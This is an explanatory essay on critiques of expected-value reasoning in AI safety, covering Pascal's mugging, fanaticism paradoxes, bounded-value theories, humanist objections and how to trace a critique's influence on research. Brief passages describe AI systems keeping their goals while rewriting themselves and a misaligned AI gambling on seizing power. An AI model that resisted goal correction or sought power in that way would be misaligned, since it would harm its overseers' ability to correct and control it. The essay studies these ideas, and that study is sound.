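# Critiques of quantitative reasoning in AI safety, the replies, and their effect on research

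## What is being criticised, and how influence on research can be detected

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that works to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Many of its members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning, often quantitative, to decide how to do the most good. They brought that movement's habits with them, especially putting a probability on an outcome and multiplying it by the stakes. Since at least 2015, humanists, sociologists, safety engineers and decision theorists have objected that this is too narrow a picture of reason. People in the field have replied, and have sometimes conceded the point. It is harder to tell whether these exchanges changed what researchers work on or how they work, because the field was changing quickly for other reasons over the same years.

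### Expected value and its route into AI safety

The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o)

Here P(o | A) is the probability of an outcome if one does A, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 100 lives, or for a vaccine project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 20,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. The clinic's expected value is 100 lives, and the vaccine project's is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives. A donor who goes by expected value alone would fund the vaccine project, even though it will very probably save nobody.

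If the values are utilities, meaning numbers for how strongly someone prefers each outcome, the same sum gives expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0 and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The calculation therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order, and much of the dispute over AI is about who supplies those amounts and on what basis.

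Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and whose essays drew many alignment researchers into the field, gave the method its slogan, "Shut up and multiply". His *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) starts from experiments in which people would pay the same to save 5,000 lives as 50,000, or gave more towards treating one sick child than towards treating eight. He took these results as failures of mental arithmetic rather than signs of moral insight. Splitting $100 among five efforts that each save 5,000 people saves 25,000, while putting it all into one effort that saves 50,000 saves twice as many. On his view, anyone who would rather save more people has already accepted the multiplication. He meant the advice for cases where lives are at stake, and was happy to value the process in other things, such as music.

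The largest numbers came from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much would be lost in an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. The calculation is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority,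 or in strong versions the overriding one. It is also open to the charge of fanaticism, which is that this reasoning favours a tiny enough probability of a large enough benefit over any certain good.

Funders adopted a milder form of the reasoning. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism now called Coefficient Giving, would make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, far above 10⁻⁸, and defined such AI as comparable in its effects to the industrial revolution. He called the cause an outlier in importance "given that we are operating in an expected-value framework". But the expected-value calculation did not decide the matter alone. Importance was one of three criteria, alongside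 neglectedness and tractability, and Karnofsky had long doubted that the problem was tractable. His doubts eased partly because conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that there was useful work to do.

### Three practices that critics run together

Objections to "quantitative reasoning" in AI safety can apply to at least three practices, which are less closely connected than critics tend to assume.

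One target of criticism is choosing what to work on by expected value, as Bostrom recommended and Karnofsky partly did. This rule is meant to guide people's own choices. Someone might reject it because they think rights should not be traded off, or because they distrust the inputs to the calculation.

Another is stating beliefs as probabilities. The best-known case is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and granted that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. People can give such estimates without being committed to maximising anything. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to expose strangers to a serious risk of death without their consent needs some idea of the probability,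 but does not need a sum over 10¹⁶ future lives.

Critics also object to modelling intelligent agents as maximisers of a utility function. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) predicted that many AIs would converge on maximising some goal and would mostly keep that goal while rewriting themselves, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. This is a claim about machines, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the people worried about them make expected-value calculations themselves.

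The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative uses of expected utility theory (how people should decide) from descriptive and predictive ones (how they do decide, or what they will choose). The theory predicts many real human choices badly, but this does not settle whether people should follow it. The same distinction applies in AI safety. Evidence that language models behave nothing like maximisers would undermine the model of agents without affecting donors' expected-value calculations. Refuting those calculations would not show that a superintelligent machine will be safe.

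The field's own writing has not always kept predictions and advice apart. *Expected Utility*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers discuss technical work, states that a rational decision maker "will" take the action with the greatest expected utility, and two sentences later that a rational agent "ought" to have preferences of that kind. A reader could reasonably be unsure whether the entry is predicting how agents behave or advising how they should.

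A critique can also reject a conclusion but keep the method. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, still compares projects by expected value, but argues against Bostrom's maxipok rule because many other projects rival the reduction of existential risk on that measure.

### What each kind of critic means by "narrow"

Humanist critics, including philosophers and rights advocates, argue that calculation crowds out political judgement, dignity and other things that are hard to quantify. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), who study the social processes by which people produce scientific and technical knowledge and by which it gains authority, criticise the field for being a narrow circle of people. They argue that its epistemic culture (the shared practices by which a community produces and certifies knowledge)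 leaves little room for outsiders. Safety engineers criticise the field for studying too narrow an object, because their own discipline looks for hazards across the whole system of machines, operators and organisations. Decision theorists criticise it for using too narrow a rule of choice, since maximising expected value is only one of several ways to act under uncertainty and gives odd results in extreme cases.

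Individual critics mix these. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp attribute to effective altruists "a narrow view of human reason" taken from decision theory and economics. They also object to false precision, writing that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies, while probabilities about human-level AI are only opinions collected from experts. This account of the theory is doubtful, since expected utility theorists often treat probabilities as degrees of belief and the formalism allows this. Their complaint that an opinion expressed as a percentage can pass for a measurement is still fair. Müller and Spielkamp say they are open to borrowing quantitative and forecasting methods, as long as rights and justice are not neglected. They mainly object to setting priorities by expected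 value, although the paper at first reads like a rejection of quantitative methods altogether.

### Which field is supposed to have changed

Critics usually contrast AI safety with AI ethics, the research community centred on fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI systems. The two groups seldom write together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80 per cent of collaborations were within one community or the other.

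The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do not accept that boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?* they defend the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation therefore counts as AI safety. They find that people in the field often talk as if it did not, either because they reserve the name for catastrophes from future systems or because they treat AI safety as a branch of engineering. They object to the first view that central technical topics, such as interpretability and robustness to attack, have no special connection to extinction. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They object to the second view that it would exclude conceptual work, including work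 on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

*What Is AI Safety?* also argues that the broad conception would do more to reduce harm, but its case for this is weaker. It compares imagined research communities and favours one that ranks projects purely by their expected contribution to preventing harm. A community that succeeded at this would do well almost by definition, but dropping the narrower focus might not produce such a community. The proposal widens the list of harms and still ranks projects by expected contribution. The critiques of 2015 to 2026 were mostly aimed at the narrower community, which effective altruism did much to shape, so if they had an effect, that community's conduct must have changed.

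The definitional dispute matters when looking for such an effect, because widening the definition of AI safety to include fairness research would broaden the field without changing what any researcher does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that two papers can report similar experiments when only one presents its results as bearing on future systems. A critique might therefore change how papers introduce their experiments but not the experiments themselves, or the reverse.

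### Why influence is hard to establish

Growth can shift a field's priorities without anybody changing their mind. People who joined AI safety in 2024, for example, may never have held the views that critics attacked in 2015. Safety papers made up well under 1 per cent of accepted papers at the leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and around 8 per cent in 2026. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold over three years.

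Research also turned towards existing systems, as critics had asked. But this shift would be expected even if nobody had read the critics, because capable language models had since appeared, and it is much easier to run and judge an experiment on a real model than to reason about a hypothetical one. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that the critics influenced research.

Changes in funding make the influence of criticism harder to detect. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. Its Future Fund had planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by the start of September. A grantee who stopped using longtermist language in 2023 may have been persuaded by the critiques, embarrassed by the collapse, or in need of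 a different donor.

Critics and researchers are also often the same people, or share a funder. One of the critics in Transformer's article on the field's insularity is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has called the surge of interest in one popular research programme "misguided". Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving. An institution that appears to answer an outside critic may therefore be acting on an argument its staff had been having for years.

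In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, the political scientist Jacobs gives three reasons why it is hard to show that ideas influenced a decision. People have incentives to misreport why they acted, most of the causal process happens inside their heads, and their ideas tend to match their material interests. Jacobs is writing about politicians, but an AI company that wants to look responsive, or a charity that does not want to admit an error, is in much the same position.

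### The four checks

Four questions, adapted from this kind of work, make it possible to handle very different cases in the same way:

1. Did the change follow the critique?
2. Do the people who made the change cite the critique?
3. Do they explain the change by it, giving its argument as their reason?
4. Is there no better explanation?

These kinds of evidence differ in what they can prove. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, classes timing as a "hoop" test, which rules out a supposed cause that came too late but doesn't confirm one that came early enough. A citation is weak evidence of influence, since authors also cite work out of courtesy or to rebut it. A missing citation is weak evidence against influence, since authors also absorb arguments from conversations they don't cite. An explanation in the decision makers' own words can come close to a "smoking gun", especially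 in a record written at the time for colleagues. The same words in a press release deserve less trust, for the reasons Jacobs gives. *Process-Tracing Research Designs* (2018), a practical guide for researchers, requires investigators to compare rival explanations with the favoured one from the start. One good way is to look at similar groups that never encountered the critique.

The checks probably tend to understate critics' influence. An argument can change what seems respectable to say long before anybody cites it, and Jacobs warns that too narrow an idea of the mechanism will miss real influence. A failed check is therefore a reason to withhold credit, but it doesn't prove that the critique had no influence.

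In an invented case, a sociologist publishes an essay in March 2023 accusing a small safety institute of basing its whole programme on its director's estimate of the chance of extinction. By January 2024 the institute has moved half its staff to testing chatbots already in use. It has also replaced its single published figure for the risk with a range and an account of why experts disagree. Both changes came after the essay, and the institute's new research plan cites it for both. But the plan's stated reasons for the move to chatbots are a new grant and access to a better model, and two other institutes that had ignored the essay made the same move that winter, so the essay gets no credit for it. The essay does pass all four checks for the change to a range. Minutes from June 2023 record the director accepting its argument about false precision, no funder had asked for the change, and the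 other institutes went on publishing single figures. Even so, the institute still ranks its projects by expected value.

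## The 2015 charge that tiny probabilities of vast losses drive AI safety

The Effective Altruism Global conference met at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, knew the movement mainly for its work on malaria nets and cage-free eggs, but most of the people he met there wanted to talk about AI. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he complained that a movement against global poverty was turning into one that funded computer science, because of an argument that could justify almost anything.

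He reported that people commonly answered his doubts by saying that even "a very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk outweighs the fight against poverty, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. Bostrom, who produced that figure, assumed that humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers, which allows 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. When he assumed that people stay on Earth, he got 10¹⁶ lives.

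Matthews thought the probabilities that people multiplied by this number were made up. In his example, a $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save 10⁻¹³ lives and waste the money. He argued that the case for donating depends on knowing which estimate is closer, and that nobody understands the risk well enough to know. He added that the same reasoning would oblige people to pay anyone who claimed the stakes were large enough, however implausible the claim, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

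### How Pascal's mugging works

In Matthews's version, a wizard says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. To see why this is awkward, suppose that giving $2,000 to a good health charity saves one life, so $10 saves 0.005 lives in expectation. If the wizard instead offers to save 1,000 people, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest, paying him saves 10⁻⁹ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁶ lives in expectation, so the charity is the better use of the $10.

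The wizard now says that he will save 10⁵² people. Matthews supposed a 10⁻¹⁷ per cent chance that this is true, which is 10⁻¹⁹, so paying saves 10³³ lives in expectation (Matthews wrote 10³²). You might reply that the bigger claim is less believable and cut your estimate by a factor of a trillion. Paying still saves 10²¹ lives. To refuse, you need a probability p that satisfies

p × 10⁵² < 0.005

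which means that p must be below 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. If the wizard adds another zero to his promise, your limit falls by another factor of ten. He can add zeros for nothing, while you need a reason for your disbelief to grow at least as fast as his promises.

The passage remained popular among sceptics, and Matt Ball reprinted it six years later in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). But effective altruists knew about the problem before Matthews raised it. Yudkowsky had devised it as a puzzle that he could not solve.

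*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" answer that leaves standard decision theory unchanged. For every imaginable stranger who will save 10⁵² people if you pay, there is an equally imaginable one who will save them only if you refuse, and the two cancel out. This seems right when the stranger's word is the only evidence. But a little more evidence on either side stops the cancelling, because even a slight imbalance is enormous when multiplied by 10⁵². Matthews raised a related worry when he suggested that AI safety work might consist of more AI research and so bring the disaster closer. A donor who cannot tell whether a grant would help or harm cannot use the size of the stakes to decide.

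### Fanaticism and what it costs to avoid it

People may be reluctant to pay the wizard partly because they dislike con men, so philosophers prefer cases without one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses Dyson's Wager, in which you have $2,000 to give. One charity will certainly save a life with it. The other funds research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might let living minds survive indefinitely. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* describes a tiny chance that your donation, and only yours, leads to arbitrarily many blissful lives. Expected value theory is called fanatical because it favours the research however small that chance is, provided the number of lives is large enough.

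*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to conclude that expected value theory is wrong. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

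Each swap looked like a good one, and the whole series looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has to accept one of three things:

- *Recklessness*: for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better.
- *Timidity*: at some point a minute drop in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size.
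- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's series of tickets. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The argument therefore applies to other theories as well as expected value theory.

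Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. Its best-known drawback is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first ticket to the last, can pay a small fee for every swap and end up with the ticket they started with.

Timid theories usually put a ceiling on value. Suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would take you almost to the ceiling. One bet on a fair coin gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second bet gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under the timid theory, the first bet is better, because the additional happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people here depend on how well things have gone in galaxies nobody can reach, because those galaxies may already have brought total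 value close to the ceiling.

One can also ignore probabilities below some threshold. But then 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the threshold are worth no more than a single life at a probability just above it. A crude version of the rule would ignore every outcome, since one can divide any outcome into variants so fine that each falls below the threshold.

Recklessness has problems beyond the original absurdity. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes that a reckless theory must rank above every prize the gamble could pay out. A reckless agent would swap whatever it won for another go, and would know this before playing. With modest further assumptions, a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Being unsure about recklessness doesn't help much, because someone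 who gives it a little credence and weighs moral theories by expected value still ends up acting recklessly.

Wilkinson weighs similar drawbacks and concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible option. He adds that people who avoid it may have to refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that fully satisfying the intuition against fanaticism requires giving up some very plausible principle, such as that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

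This weakens Matthews's argument somewhat. We normally have good reason to drop a way of reasoning if it has absurd implications in extreme cases, but here the alternatives have absurd implications too. It still does not follow that anyone should donate because of a 10⁻¹⁷ chance, since the philosophers stipulate their probabilities and Matthews's complaint was that the donors had made theirs up.

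### Whether the probabilities are tiny

Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, replied to Matthews within days. He mainly argued that the case for AI safety was not a Pascal's mugging, an argument that relies on a tiny probability of a vast loss. MIRI had disowned that style of argument years before. Matthews had questioned whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence would give a machine power over people, and had suggested that AIs might remain mere tools. Carey said these were reasons to be uncertain, and that an uncertain person's guesses should be nearer 50 per cent than 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰ (his rounding of Matthews's figures).

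Carey also quoted Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, who had compared reducing existential risk to volunteering for a US presidential campaign. The chance that one volunteer swings the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether campaigning is worthwhile, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject it simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

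The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Matthews's smaller number in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hit him in the same second. It is also the day of a tied Trump–Sanders election, and he has his second winning lottery ticket in his pocket. Multiplying rough odds for each event gives about 10⁻⁶⁵, so a donation with that chance of helping would be about as likely to help as all these events are to happen together.

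Alexander's blunter claim, that "nothing is ever 10^-66", is false, because very specific outcomes are often that improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards, for example, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. His argument still works because "safety research helps" covers a great many possible outcomes.

Carey's reply is less secure, because it runs together the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that a given piece of work averts one:

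P(grant averts catastrophe) = P(catastrophe without the grant) × P(grant prevents it, if it would otherwise happen)

Carey's arguments bear mostly on the first factor, which could be 10 per cent while the second is minute. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in David Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), suggested 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible credence that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $1 million grant has a 10⁻⁸ chance of averting one, and Matthews's $1,000 donation has a 10⁻¹¹ chance. The chance for the donation is a million times higher than Matthews's optimistic figure, but ten thousand times lower than the pessimistic end of Wiblin's range for a campaign volunteer.

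Thorstad mentions several thresholds below which a probability might be ignored, including about 10⁻⁵ from Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The donation's 10⁻¹¹ chance of success is small enough to ignore by the first two but not by the third. Greaves and MacAskill would rather apply the test to society's effort as a whole, which seems reasonable, since otherwise one could make any large project look fanatical by dividing its budget into small enough pieces. But the comparison with elections is weaker at that level, because a whole campaign has a good chance of deciding an election, while the whole $1 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success on the lower bound.

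The comparison can also be made without the 10⁵² future lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone is worth 80,000 lives, so spending $1 billion on it costs $12,500 per life. The ordinary charity is better, at $2,000 per life. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the AI work costs $1,250 per life and is better than the charity. The two break even at a chance of about 1 in 16,000, roughly six times Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. Above that, the case for AI safety doesn't require a Pascal's mugging, as Carey and Wiblin said. It doesn't require counting future people either, though at the lower bound it still does.

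### "Even a 1 per cent chance"

Newer arguments start from larger probabilities. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell offers what he calls an ultra-minimal case. He argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that a risk of that size calls for urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take.

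A commenter replied that even if the 1 per cent is right, safety research may achieve nothing, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. Carey's reply had the same gap ten years earlier. The 1 per cent is the chance that the danger arrives, and it does not measure whether a particular project reduces that danger. Yetter-Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to comment.

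Elsewhere he claims more generally that if a model of the future implies extremely high stakes and deserves just 1 per cent credence, the expected stakes are high, whatever the other 99 per cent implies. Thorstad, whose models of extinction risk make preventing extinction look much less valuable, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He has in mind the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is very high now but will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad thinks that when he challenges this hypothesis, longtermists assign it a modest probability instead of producing new evidence, and rely on the size of the future to keep the expected value high.

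Thorstad offers a silly rival to the time of perils, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas songs for ever. This would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Detailed stories about the far future exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities, and a claim with several demanding parts does not get 1 per cent by default. A longtermist may also ask for 1 per cent on each of three claims, about the time of perils, a huge future population and the right decision theory. If each figure is conditional on the ones before, the combined probability is one in a million.

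Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was using illustrative numbers to explain how expected value works, because Thorstad's paper had treated an "inconclusive" hypothesis as dealt with. He is right that an unproven hypothesis can still matter a great deal. But expected value reasoning doesn't establish how likely the hypothesis is, and another commenter was probably right that the real disagreement is over whether the credence should be very low, say below 1 in 10,000.

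The ultra-minimal argument for AI safety withstands this charge better than the longtermist one because it doesn't assume a billion years of calm ahead. If there is a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence soon, and a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone, the expected loss is 8 million people now alive. The evidence for the 1 per cent figure is also far stronger than it was in 2015.

### A ceiling on value

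MacAskill has tried to remove the source of fanaticism. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), his draft of a theory he is developing with Tarsney, starts from the idea that a universe filled with copies of the single best life would be a poor one. It treats the possible kinds of experience as points on a landscape. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it, and each further near-copy adds less light. A world's value is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

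In a toy version with nine cells, a cell that receives an amount x of welfare has brightness x ÷ (x + 1). The first unit brings it to 0.5, three units to 0.75, and no amount brings it to 1. A world of identical lives, which can light only six of the nine cells, stays below 6 however many lives it contains, while a varied one can approach 9. Because total value has a maximum, V_max, no gamble with probability p can beat a sure good B (against a baseline of nothing) when

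p < V(B) ÷ V_max

The theory gives a reason to stop trading with the devil, because at some point ten times more happy life would be almost entirely repeats.

But the view that value has a ceiling faces what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If bad experiences saturate too, then adding vastly more agony to a world that already contains enough of it makes things hardly any worse. He considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a hard ceiling when a logarithm has diminishing returns and no upper limit. MacAskill needs the ceiling because, with a logarithm, the devil can still win by offering much bigger multiples.

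The view helps Matthews's donor less than one might expect. MacAskill wants value to add up almost linearly in normal circumstances, so the ceiling has to be very high. If it equals 10⁴⁰ good lives, the formula ranks one certain life above a gamble, however large the prize, only when the gamble's probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰. A wizard with a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of delivering a near-perfect universe still offers about 10²¹ lives in expectation, so the donor should still give him $10. The ceiling mainly rules out risking an already magnificent civilisation for a tiny chance of a better one.

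### What changed after 2015

Some effective altruists responded directly to Matthews. *Effective altruism is a big tent* called his article well worth reading, said the movement needed to take his criticisms seriously, and rejected the idea that world poverty is a "rounding error". This reply came after his article and cites it, which meets the first two tests for whether the article changed how people in the movement talked about one another's causes.

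The evidence that Matthews changed the case for AI safety is much weaker. Karnofsky's 2016 announcement, which gave a probability that was far from tiny, came after the article, but Karnofsky attributed his change of mind partly to conversations about technical problems. If MIRI had dropped the tiny-probability argument years earlier, as Carey said, Matthews can't have caused that change. Slate Star Codex also said that the AI risk movement seldom used the argument. Carey and Slate Star Codex were both defending the movement, and Matthews had heard the argument repeatedly from people at the conference, so the leading organisations had probably dropped it while many of their supporters had not. Some supporters still use it. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right and concludes that cutting existential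 risk by 10⁻²⁰ creates 10²⁸ lives.

The philosophical work also has its own sources. Beckstead and Thomas take the notion of recklessness from work Beckstead published in 2013, and MacAskill presents his theory as a solution to old paradoxes about population. The philosophical work has not obviously redirected anyone's research. In an interview with Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill talked mostly about the character of AI systems and about making them averse to risk, so that a misaligned one would choose a modest guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. This resembles the caution that critics wanted from donors, but MacAskill's stated reason for it is the danger of a takeover.

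In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls talking to three people who then went further into AI: Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the technology, and he works for Coefficient Giving, the funder whose AI programme Karnofsky announced. He does not return to the argument about tiny probabilities, and his reversal does not settle it. As a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post observed, people who were right about where AI was heading did not necessarily make it safer.

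The 2015 conference was on the record for journalists, and Matthews says the organisers changed that rule for every later conference because of him.

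## The humanist charge that calculation leaves out politics and judgement

Matthews complained that effective altruists had made up their probabilities, a fault that better probabilities could in principle fix. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan drew on his account of the Google conference in *Stop the robot apocalypse* (2015), her London Review of Books review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, but better figures would not answer her complaint. She thought it suspicious that the movement's reasoning led from malaria nets to computers, since this let people in Silicon Valley believe that their own work was of overwhelming humanitarian importance. Her main objection, however, also applied to the movement's work on poverty, where the evidence is much better.

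### Taking institutions as given

MacAskill advised his readers to ask how much difference one more donation, or one more person in a given career, would make. Srinivasan's argument against this has roughly four steps:

1. Effective altruists judge an act by the difference it makes at the margin, on the assumption that everyone else carries on as before.
2. The deep sources of misery, among which she counts international finance, debt, imperialism and racial and gender subordination, change only when many people act together.
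3. Nobody can put useful figures on the value of such a change or on the chance of bringing it about.
4. So the method either passes over these causes or falls back on the common sense that it was supposed to improve on.

She concluded that effective altruism has been a conservative movement, with the least to add where a problem is most political. She asked what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be. Answering would mean estimating the value of a world so different that even the people in it might be unrecognisable. She granted that the movement's principles don't rule out revolution, and that a movement committed to doing the most good might even end up supporting one.

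Effective altruists discussed the review online, and many welcomed it. The person who opened the discussion admitted to feeling defensive but urged the others to learn from the review. The reply to the reviewer's third premise was that one can roughly estimate the expected value of working for a reformed system and compare it with the next best option. On this view, politics is a cause like any other, though the estimates are worse.

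That left the first premise, where one version of the objection worried the discussion's author more. A reform might be a poor bet for each person but a very good one for all of them together. Suppose it would save a million lives, but only if 1,000 people drop their other work to campaign for it, and each could instead save 100 lives by donating. Someone who is sure that nobody else will join should donate. If all 1,000 reason this way, they save 100,000 lives in total instead of a million.

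She goes wrong only if she treats other people's behaviour as fixed, which is what Srinivasan accused effective altruists of doing. The arithmetic itself allows for campaigning. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the other 999 will join, her joining is worth an expected 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 lives, as much as donating, and if the chance is any higher, she should campaign. The discussion compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, but people who all want the same result are better placed than prisoners, because they need only a plan and some confidence that the others will stick to it.

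The review had little visible effect on priorities. The person who opened the discussion could at first name little to do differently, except to explain the choice of causes better so that critics would not think the movement had ignored theirs. Later it seemed to them that coordination also needed more thought. Another participant believed that effective altruists were already moving towards systemic change. If so, the review did not cause that shift. The review therefore passes the first two checks for prompting a conversation, but fails the last for prompting a change of direction.

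One participant thought Srinivasan instead wanted effective altruists to learn how power works from socialist, feminist and anti-racist scholars before they estimated anything.

### What an impartial view can miss

Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, developed that thought into an argument about method. Crary is a philosopher at the New School in New York, and her essay is much angrier than Srinivasan's review. The core of it is this:

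1. To compare benefits to anyone, anywhere and at any time, effective altruists and longtermists judge from an abstract, impartial standpoint, the "point of view of the universe".
2. To recognise a structural injustice, one has to understand the history and workings of the particular institutions that keep it going.
3. The abstract standpoint leaves that understanding out.
4. So people who adopt it cannot properly see such injustices, let alone weigh them.

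Crary adds that the mistake helps the institutions responsible, because they survive partly by hiding the suffering they cause.

Crary knew that Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired effective altruism, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo had argued that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from assessing social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. She thinks this reply "falls flat" because the mistake happens before any calculation begins, and someone who has misunderstood an injustice will not correct that by including it in the calculation.

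Crary's third premise is the weak one, because someone can be impartial about whose suffering counts and still know where it comes from. A historian can spend years studying how one city's lenders kept black families out of its better districts, and then count a child's illness there exactly as she would count one anywhere else. Crary shows that an uninformed calculation is likely to go wrong, but she doesn't show that an impartial one has to be uninformed.

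Another part of her argument is harder to answer. She says a detached approach hides just and unjust relationships that help determine what it is right to do. Imagine two villages that have lost their farmland, one to drought and the other to a mining company that took it by fraud. The company can afford to restore only one village's land, and would do slightly more good by helping the village hit by drought. If it goes by total wellbeing, it should help that village, but most people would say it owes the other village its land back. Counting uncompensated theft as a bad feature of an outcome doesn't quite capture the objection, because the debt belongs to the company, and a passing donor with the same money would not owe it.

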